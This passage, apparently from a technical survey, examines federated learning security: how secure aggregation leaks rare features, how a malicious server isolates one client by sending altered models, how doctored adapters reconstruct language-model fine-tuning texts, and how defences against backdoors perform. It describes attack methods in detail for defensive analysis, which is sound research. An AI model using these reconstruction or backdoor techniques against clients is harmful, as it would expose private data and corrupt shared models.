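Secure aggregation gives rare features less protection. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues, 2025) shows that if only one client has a non-zero value in some entry, the sum reveals that value exactly. In a keyboard model with one row of weights per word, this could happen in the row for a rare surname. Their protocol reveals an entry of the sum only if at least $t$ clients contributed to it, but it also shows the server which entries of each client's update are non-zero. Suimon and colleagues consider this a minor risk, but in the keyboard model those entries would reveal which words the user typed.

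Some attacks infer facts about the clients' data without recovering the data. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) describes a passive attacker who sees only the sums of updates. Over many rounds, the attacker separates out a few features of each client's updates, which is more accurate than trying to separate out the complete updates. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) reports that a server training a question-answering model could extract information about the distribution of the clients' data from summed gradients and use it to plant a backdoor.

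*EIFL* (2026) extends the usual masking protocol to hide the sum from the server. But the clients still need the new model, and some of them may be malicious. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) presents an attack in which a client manipulates its own updates to reconstruct other clients' data, and finds that standard defences for robustness or privacy can make the leak worse. So a size limit, which protects the model, may not protect clients from each other.

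### Different models for different clients

A malicious server can isolate one client's update however many others take part. The attack by Pasquini and colleagues works because an update depends on the model the client receives. The server sends the target the normal model and everyone else a model that can't learn.

Many networks use the ReLU activation, which outputs zero for negative inputs. If the server sets a neuron's weights to 0 and its bias to −1, the neuron receives −1 for every example and always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights have no effect on the output, so their gradient is zero as well. With such neurons in the right places, the clients' updates consist entirely of zeros, apart from the bias of the final layer, which the server can ignore. The sum then equals the target's update:

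$$0 + 0 + \dots + \Delta_{\text{target}} + \dots + 0 = \Delta_{\text{target}}$$

The attack would work equally well if a trusted party added up the updates, so it doesn't contradict any proof about the aggregation protocol. A size check doesn't stop it, because a vector of zeros is within every limit and the target is an honest client that has clipped its update.

Clients can easily notice an update of zeros and refuse to submit it. Pasquini and colleagues therefore designed a version that disables only a few weights. The server trains the target's copy of the model so that two chosen parameters have a non-zero gradient only if a certain image is in the batch. In everyone else's copy, the gradient of these two parameters is always zero. The server can then tell from the sum whether the target has the image, and all other entries look normal.

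On a network where the two parameters made up about 0.0007% of the total, the attack detected the target image every time it was present. It sometimes mistook a similar image for the target, but its overall accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 images and above 96% in the worst case.

To prevent these attacks, clients can compare hashes of the models they received. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes. Each client signs its hash and sends it to the others through the server. If the hashes differ, the clients stop before submitting anything. The signatures keep the server from altering the hashes, as long as clients have a trusted way to look up each other's keys. This adds a round of communication unless the protocol can attach the hashes to its set-up messages. Bell and colleagues prove the privacy of their protocols assuming that the server sends every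 client the same model, and recommend hashes to enforce this.

The clients can also make their masks depend on the model. Each client in a pair expands their common seed together with the model it received. If two honest clients have different models, their masks don't cancel and the sum turns into random numbers. Unlike exchanging hashes, this needs no additional round.

Neither method detects a harmful model that the server sends to every client. Both also fail in personalised federated learning, where clients are supposed to have different models, and in asynchronous learning, where clients start from different versions of the global model.

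### Doctored adapters for language models

In *From Efficiency to Leakage*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the same principle to fine-tuning language models with small adapters. They placed an adapter with up to thousands of neurons directly after the layer that turns words into numbers. Each neuron responds only to a narrow range of inputs, so ideally one training text activates one neuron once. After training, the server divides the change in the neuron's weights by the change in its bias to recover the text's numerical form, then translates that back into words.

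In tests by Shi and colleagues, ten clients had 800 texts each and used secure aggregation. The victim received the working adapter, and the other nine received a version whose neurons almost never responded. The researchers report recovering 59–79% of the victim's texts, although one of their detailed results is 53%. The recovered texts were nearly identical to the originals with plain gradient descent, while those recovered with the more common AdamW optimiser contained wrong words but usually kept the meaning.

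Clipping doesn't help against this attack because it multiplies the changes in the weights and the bias by the same factor, which cancels when the server divides one by the other. Comparing hashes would stop the server from singling out one client, but the server could still send the working adapter to all ten and recover texts without knowing whose they were. A more effective precaution is to fix the model's architecture in the clients' software, so that the software rejects an adapter with an unfamiliar activation function.

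### Malicious-server proofs and input checks

RoFL and ACORN-detect claim privacy even against a malicious server. As described earlier, Ma and colleagues object that the usual simulator has to change the masks later, which it can't do once clients have committed to them.

Without an input check, the simulator can change the masks because the proof treats the function that expands seeds into masks as a random oracle, an imaginary table of random outputs that the simulator fills in as needed. If a masked update is 22, the simulator can later enter a mask of 15 to make the update 7, or 13 to make it 9.

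With an input check, a simulator that has committed to 15 can't switch to 13 unless it has secret information about the commitment scheme, such as the exponent $a$ for which $g^a = h$ in a Pedersen commitment. With that information, it could open the commitment to either number. Ma and colleagues accept that a proof might work this way.

Secret-sharing the whole update, as EIFFeL does, could avoid the problem because there are no expanded masks to adjust, but it requires much more communication.

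### Whom the clients have to trust

| Arrangement | Updates stay hidden if | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| One semi-honest server | the server follows the protocol and colludes with few clients | it can send altered models or falsely accuse clients |
| One malicious server | enough clients are honest and they verify the model they receive | colluding clients help unmask updates |
| Two servers | at least one operator refuses to pool shares | the operators can read every update |
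| Trusted hardware | the chip resists attack and runs the expected code | an attacker can read every update |

It can be reasonable to assume that the server is semi-honest. If it followed the protocol during training, anyone who later obtains its records, by theft or court order, learns only what the trusted party would have revealed. The assumption fails if someone takes control of the server while it is running. A company that trains a model on its own customers' phones also writes the app that runs on them, so those customers already trust it with more than the protocol requires.

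The privacy of the two-server arrangement depends on how independent the two operators are. One organisation can rarely run two independent servers. Two companies that rent machines from the same cloud provider, use the same administrator or answer to the same court are not fully independent either. The arrangement is most convincing when the second operator would be harmed by a leak and gains nothing from the model, as might be the case for a patients' association.

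A second server doesn't prevent attacks with altered models, since the operator that distributes the model can still send clients different versions. The other server could publish a hash of the correct model, which clients would compare with a hash of the model they received.

Another approach uses a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a protected area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read. *SoK: Verifiable Integrity Claims for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains how clients can verify what runs inside. The chip computes a hash of the enclave's code and settings and signs it together with a new number that the client chose. The client checks the signature and compares the hash with the value it expects. Because the number is new each time, the server can't replay an old answer.

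The program inside the enclave can read every update, so it computes the norm directly. It can clip oversized updates instead of rejecting them, and clients don't have to take minutes to produce proofs. But a flaw in the chip exposes all the updates at once, and Rizzini and colleagues note that recent attacks on processor designs often weaken the protection. The signature shows only which program is running, so someone the clients trust has to inspect the program and confirm that it releases nothing except the sum.

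### What differential privacy adds

None of these arrangements limits what the sum itself reveals. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) makes this point about medical donors, whose membership in a study an attacker may infer from the published result. Differential privacy does limit it, by adding noise so that the result would be almost as likely if any one client had stayed away. For two groups $G$ and $G'$ that differ by one client, and for any set $O$ of possible results,

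$$\Pr[M(G)\in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(G')\in O]+\delta$$

Here $M$ is the noisy sum, and smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean more privacy.

The noise has to be large enough to hide the largest change that one client can cause. Without a norm limit, this change has no maximum, so no finite amount of noise is enough. With a limit of $B$, adding or removing a client moves the sum by at most $B$. For $\varepsilon$ below 1, it is sufficient to add normally distributed noise to every entry with standard deviation

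$$\sigma = \frac{B\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

For $B = 3$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the noise added to each weight has a standard deviation of about 29. In a model with a million weights, the noise vector then has a norm of about 29,000. Dividing by 1,000 clients reduces this to 29 in the average, nearly ten times the largest norm that the average update can have. The noise does less harm than this ratio suggests because it points in a random direction, but the ratio explains why strong guarantees need very large groups or small models. Privacy losses also add up over the rounds.

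A client that wants this protection needs to clip its own update. The zero-knowledge proof that verifies the clipping protects the model, and the client's privacy doesn't depend on it, because a malicious client that exceeds the limit weakens only its own privacy.

If the server adds the noise after computing the sum, the noise protects clients from people who see the model but not from the server, which knows the exact sum. Pasquini and colleagues point out that a malicious server can also omit the noise. To protect against the server as well, each client can add a small part of the noise before masking its update. Colluding clients may omit their parts, so honest clients have to add somewhat more.

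Noise from the clients conflicts with the size check. In the example, each of the 1,000 clients would add noise with a standard deviation of $29/\sqrt{1{,}000}\approx 0.92$ per entry, which has a norm of about 920. If the server checked the noisy update, it would have to raise the limit from 3 to more than 900, and a malicious client could use the whole limit for a backdoor. If the server checked only the update before the noise was added, the client could hide the backdoor in the noise. The client would also have to prove that it drew the noise at random, which none of the size checks described above covers.

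With two servers, the conflict disappears. The servers check the original update using its shares, and each adds the full amount of noise to its total before they combine the totals. This protects clients even if one server leaves its noise out.

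## Adding defences that work alongside the size limit

An attacker who stays within the size limit can still plant a backdoor by taking part in many rounds and targeting inputs that honest clients rarely have. Other defences can make this harder, but many need information that secure aggregation hides. The easiest defences to add use only the summed model. Others need the summed updates from small groups of clients, and the most demanding need the individual updates.

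### Adding noise to the sum

The server can add random noise to the sum of the updates, which may drown out a small malicious contribution. Differential privacy turns this into a guarantee. If $O$ in the earlier definition is the set of sums that would leave a working backdoor in the model, then for one malicious client

$$\Pr[\text{backdoor with the attacker}] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{backdoor without the attacker}] + \delta$$

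For $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, an attacker could raise the chance of an outcome from 0.1% to at most about 0.17% in one round. But the noise this requires would overwhelm most models. In the earlier example with a million weights and 1,000 clients, the noise in the average had a norm of 29, while each update's norm was limited to 3.

An attacker who persists over many rounds can also overcome the noise. In that example, one malicious client can shift the average by 0.003 per round, and the noise along the same direction has a standard deviation of about 0.029. The malicious shifts all point the same way, so after $K$ rounds they add up to $0.003K$. The noise partly cancels across rounds, so its standard deviation grows only to about $0.029\sqrt{K}$. If training corrects neither, the total shift equals the noise's standard deviation after about 93 rounds.

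Practical defences use less noise and give up the guarantee. FLAME combines noise with clipping and a filter. When Fenaux and colleagues attacked it on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 56% with two malicious clients out of 20 and 98% with eight. Lian and colleagues' mixed results, described earlier, also come from noise combined with clipping. Neither study isolates the effect of the noise, so an operator who adds noise for privacy shouldn't count on it to stop backdoors.

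### Letting clients test the new model

The server can also have each new model tested before accepting it. In *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), randomly chosen clients test the model on their own data and vote on whether to accept it. They test only the summed model, so the individual updates stay hidden.

A backdoor often has side effects on ordinary inputs. For every class, a client measures the share of its examples that belong to the class but get another label, and the share that wrongly get this class's label. It then calculates how each error rate changed from the previous model, which gives 20 numbers for ten classes. The client votes to reject the new model if these changes are unusually far from their nearest neighbours among the changes between earlier accepted models.

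The server rejects the model if at least $q$ of the $v$ voters object. Suppose that up to $a$ voters are malicious and up to $h$ honest ones misjudge the model. A correct result requires

$$a + h < q \le v - a - h$$

With ten voters, one malicious and three mistaken, $q$ must be 5 or 6.

Andreina and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and handwritten characters, with ten voters per round, a history of about 20 models and $q = 5$. The voters caught every model replacement, although none of them had any backdoor inputs. They wrongly rejected 2–3% of clean CIFAR-10 models, compared with 11–19% when the server did the testing alone. An adaptive attacker made sure its model passed the test on its own data. It never got past the clients and server voting together, but it got past the server alone a third of the time in two of three settings.

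A size limit already stops model replacement. Andreina and colleagues didn't test an attacker that builds up a backdoor within a limit, and such an attacker would probably be harder to catch. The test compares successive models, so a small shift looks normal and then becomes part of the history that later models are compared with. A backdoor that responds only to an artificial mark may also barely change the errors on unmarked images. Voting is therefore most useful as a backup, for example if the size check has a software fault.

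With models of 10 MB each, the defence requires every selected client to download about 200 MB of model history, or an estimated 20 MB with compression. A rejection also discards the honest clients' work from that round.

### Fine-tuning on clean data

The server can try to remove a backdoor, instead of looking for it, by training the summed model further on data it trusts. Fenaux and colleagues used 2,000 images for this, which is 4% of the CIFAR-10 training data and slightly less than one client held. Using more data hardly improved the result. The images could come from public sources, volunteers or a trusted client.

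They started from an existing method for centrally trained models, which begins with a high learning rate to push the model away from the backdoor. In federated models, this often destroyed the weights, so they limited the size of each gradient, which solved the problem. The server can't measure the success rate of an unknown backdoor, so it has to decide when to stop without that measurement. In their tests, it could keep the version with the highest accuracy on clean data.

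Fine-tuning alone failed against one malicious client among 20, with an attack success rate of 87%. The attacker enlarged its updates until the backdoor was too strong to remove without damaging the model. A size limit prevents this enlargement. Fenaux and colleagues therefore argue for combining the two kinds of defence, because limits and filters stop large deviations from the honest updates and fine-tuning removes small ones. An attacker can succeed only if some deviation is small enough to pass the first defence and large enough to survive the second.

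The table shows their results on CIFAR-10. They count a defence as broken when the attack success rate reaches about 50%. The rates and accuracies are for the smallest number of attackers that broke the combination, or for eight attackers if no tested number broke it.

| First defence | Attackers needed to break it alone | With fine-tuning | Success rate | Accuracy | What the server must see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
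| Size limit | 1 | 4 | 68% | 84% | Sum, if a hidden check enforces the limit |
| Median of group averages | 2 | 2 | 85% | 79% | Group sums |
| Krum | 1 | more than 8 | 27% | 76% | Distances between updates |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | more than 8 | 36% | 80% | Distances and angles between updates |
| FLAME | 2 | more than 8 | 14% | 75% | Angles between updates, and their norms |

The three strongest combinations all use filters that compare individual updates, which the server can't do under ordinary secure aggregation. "Unbroken" also overstates their results, since a backdoor that works on 36% of the target inputs could still do harm. Accuracy was 7 to 11 percentage points lower than with a size limit alone against the same eight attackers.

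Combining a size limit with fine-tuning is the only option in the table that requires no information about the clients' updates beyond their sum. This makes it the simplest upgrade for an operator who already has a hidden size check and some clean data.

These results depend on how good the attacks were. Fenaux and colleagues argue that the best attack on the first defence is also the best attack on the combination, because it deviates as far as the first defence allows. But two equally large deviations may differ in how well they survive fine-tuning. In the earlier example of a corner pixel that is always black, fine-tuning on clean images would leave the malicious weight unchanged, just as honest training does. Deep networks reuse weights for many features, so they are less likely to have a weight that clean data leaves completely unchanged. An attacker could still search for directions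 that clean data hardly affects, and a tester should try this.

### Revealing the sums of small groups

A malicious update is easier to detect in the sum of a small group because fewer honest updates are added to it. *SAFELearning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigns clients to groups in every round. Clients in a group use pairwise masks to hide their updates from the server. A second set of masks between groups covers only the lower digits of each group's sum, so the server can read the higher digits.

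The server measures how far each group is from the current model. If the distances vary much more than in recent rounds, it replaces the most distant group with the current model and repeats the test. Clients submit their updates before they learn the grouping, so attackers can't easily spread themselves evenly across the groups. If 27 attackers are assigned at random to 27 groups, the chance that each group gets exactly one is below one in ten billion.

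In tests with 1,000 clients in 27 groups, the server detected all attacks near the end of training in most settings, and the backdoors failed. When attackers outnumbered the groups, training stalled because the server replaced most groups.

Zhang and colleagues' method is a poor complement to a size limit because it assumes that attackers must enlarge their updates. Suppose 37 clients send mutually perpendicular updates of norm 3, so the sum has a norm of about 18.2. If one client is malicious and sends an update of norm 3 in a new direction that is still perpendicular to the others, the sum's norm stays the same. The higher digits would expose a huge update, but they show almost nothing once a limit has excluded such updates.

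A server with group sums could compare them in other ways, but the results in the table above aren't promising. The median of group averages needs only these sums, but two attackers broke it even with fine-tuning. Repeating the calculation with ten different groupings didn't help, and would also give the server many overlapping sums, from which it might work out individual updates.

Smaller groups also protect clients less. If all the other clients in an honest client's group collude with the server, the server learns the higher digits of that client's update. When 5% of all clients collude, the chance of this is 1 in 160,000 in a random group of five and 1 in 400 in a random group of three.

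To limit the leak, Zhang and colleagues hide more digits in smaller groups. For a group of $k$ clients, the revealed values should be no finer than

$$R = 2d\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{k}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance within which an observer tries to locate a client's update. This gives $R = 0.03d$ for 37 clients, $0.21d$ for five and $0.59d$ for two. They derive the formula by matching an upper limit on the observer's error for a group to the limit for the sum of all clients. Two equal limits don't prove that the leaks are equal, and the server sees the group sums as well as the overall sum. An operator should therefore treat the formula as a rule of thumb.

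### Why comparing updates costs more

A client can prove that its own update is small because it knows every entry. It can't prove on its own how far that update is from another client's, which it doesn't know, so the servers or the other clients have to compute the distance jointly on hidden data.

There are also many more distances than norms. For $n$ clients with $\ell$ weights, checking all norms takes $n\ell$ squares, while comparing all pairs takes

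$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\,\ell$$

With 100 clients and a million weights, computing the distance between every pair of updates takes 4.95 billion squarings, compared with 100 million for checking the size of each update. Many aggregation rules then sort the distances, which is slow when the values are hidden.

Comparing each update with one public reference vector $u_0$ is much cheaper. The inner product $\langle u_0, x\rangle$ is a sum of hidden entries multiplied by public numbers, and both secret shares and Pedersen commitments support that directly. To check that the cosine of the angle between $x$ and $u_0$ is at least $c$, the verifiers can avoid division and square roots by testing

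$$\langle u_0, x\rangle \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \langle u_0, x\rangle^2 \ge c^2\,\lVert u_0\rVert_2^2\,\lVert x\rVert_2^2$$

For $x = (3, -2)$, $u_0 = (1, 0)$ and $c = 0.5$, the second condition is $9 \ge 3.25$, so the update passes. The first condition is needed to reject $(-3, -2)$, which also satisfies the second. An L2 check already computes the squared norm, so this test adds little work.

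A direction check further restricts the updates that pass the size limit. If an update's norm is at most $B$ and its cosine similarity to a reference direction is at least $c$, it can move the model by at most $B\sqrt{1-c^2}$ perpendicular to that direction, which is $0.87B$ for $c = 0.5$ and $0.44B$ for $c = 0.9$. The size limit is still needed because a well-aligned update can be very large.

### Robust rules on hidden updates

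Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *PRoVEFL*, run several of these rules with two or more servers. Clients encrypt their updates with homomorphic encryption, which lets the servers calculate with numbers they can't read. All servers must cooperate to decrypt a result. The system supports three main rules:

- Krum adds up each update's squared distances to its nearest neighbours and keeps the update with the lowest total.
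- The trimmed mean discards the largest and smallest values of each weight before averaging.
- FLTrust compares each update with one that the server trained on clean data. It gives well-aligned updates more weight and ignores those that point away from the reference.

The communication they report for 100,000 weights and two servers shows the effect of pairwise comparison:

| Clients | L2 limit | FLTrust | Trimmed mean | Krum |
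|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 GB | 0.026 GB | 0.061 GB | 0.11 GB |
| 50 | 0.005 GB | 0.13 GB | 0.82 GB | 3.2 GB |
| 100 | 0.005 GB | 0.26 GB | 2.3 GB | 13 GB |

From 50 to 100 clients, FLTrust's communication doubles and Krum's quadruples.

To make sorting fast, the servers decrypt the differences between updates after multiplying them by a secret number $r$. This preserves the order of the updates, but it may not hide them from a server that colludes with clients. Kasyap and colleagues add a small random number to each result to disguise $r$, but that number has to stay below $r/2$ to preserve the order. Suppose $r = 1{,}000$ and two colluding clients have entries of 40 and 10. If the servers see the difference between these entries as 30,200, the colluders can divide by 30 to estimate $r$ at about 1,007. If the difference between an honest client's entry and 10 then appears as 7,350,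 dividing by 1,007 gives about 7.3, so the true difference must be 7 and the honest client's entry 17.

The published commitments also have the form $g^x$ without a random factor, so anyone can find small entries by trying possible values, as in Feldman's basic scheme. Kasyap and colleagues claim privacy as long as one server is honest, but a builder would have to fix both problems before relying on that claim.

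The evidence on backdoors is also weak. Accuracy fell only slightly with up to 40% malicious clients, but a successful backdoor leaves accuracy almost unchanged. Showing that the rules stopped a backdoor would require measuring the attack success rate.

Hou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PriRoAgg*, warn that even the exact distances between pairs of updates may help a server reconstruct the updates. Their single-server system is meant to reveal only totals of certain statistics over all clients. The clients secret-share their updates with each other and use a proof based on Prio's to show that they calculated correctly. Privacy holds if the server is semi-honest and no more than a set number of clients collude with it.

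Some rules against backdoors need only such totals. Hou and colleagues review one that uses the signs of the clients' entries to adjust the learning rate for each weight. If the updates from 60 of 100 clients would increase a weight and the other 40 would decrease it, the server needs only these two counts. Hou and colleagues built protocols for two robust rules and report that they withstood several attacks, including backdoors. As in EIFFeL, each client has to process shares of every other client's update.

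In the system by Lesaignoux and colleagues, the server sees every update, so the system doesn't provide secure aggregation. Instead, the server proves to outsiders that it applied a filter correctly, without revealing the updates or which clients it excluded. This suits a consortium that trusts its server with the updates but wants to audit the result.

The filter scales the clients' vectors to equal length, adds them up, and excludes those whose cosine similarity with the total is below a threshold. This avoids pairwise comparisons. The server restores the original lengths before averaging, so the filter still needs a separate size limit. With the core version of the filter, accuracy fell by an average of 2.7 percentage points across six attacks, none of which was a backdoor attack. Generating and verifying the proofs took minutes at the scale tested, and the proofs took up hundreds of megabytes.

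### Honest clients with unusual data

A filter may reject an honest client because its data is unusual. For example, a hospital that treats a rare disease may send updates that point in a different direction from all the others, and if the filter rejects them, the model won't learn from that hospital's patients. A size limit is easier for honest clients to meet, because they can shorten an update and keep its direction, but they can't correct an unusual direction without changing what they have learned.

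Honest clients can fail a direction check. If $n$ honest updates have equal norms and are perpendicular to each other, each has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with their average, or 0.2 for 25 clients. A threshold of 0.9 would reject them all. Comparing complete models instead of updates avoids these rejections but weakens the test, because models that started from the same weights are nearly parallel whatever their clients did.

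A filter that always divides clients into two groups does harm when no client is malicious. Lesaignoux and colleagues acknowledge that it could exclude up to half the honest clients. They suggest first testing whether the gap between the groups is large enough to justify a split. They also offer a fixed threshold, which need not exclude anyone. On handwriting from different people, their filter classified all clients correctly under five of the six attacks and misclassified between 9% and 19% of them under the sixth.

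Fenaux and colleagues repeated their tests with data divided unevenly between clients. Their three strongest combinations still resisted eight attackers, whose success rates were between 13% and 38%. Accuracy was 3 to 5 percentage points lower than with evenly divided data, but the filter may not have caused the drop, because uneven data can reduce accuracy even without one.

These results address only part of the objection, because average accuracy can stay high while the model is inaccurate for a small group of clients. Before deploying a filter, an operator should train the model with and without it, with no attackers present, and compare accuracy for the clients with the most unusual data.
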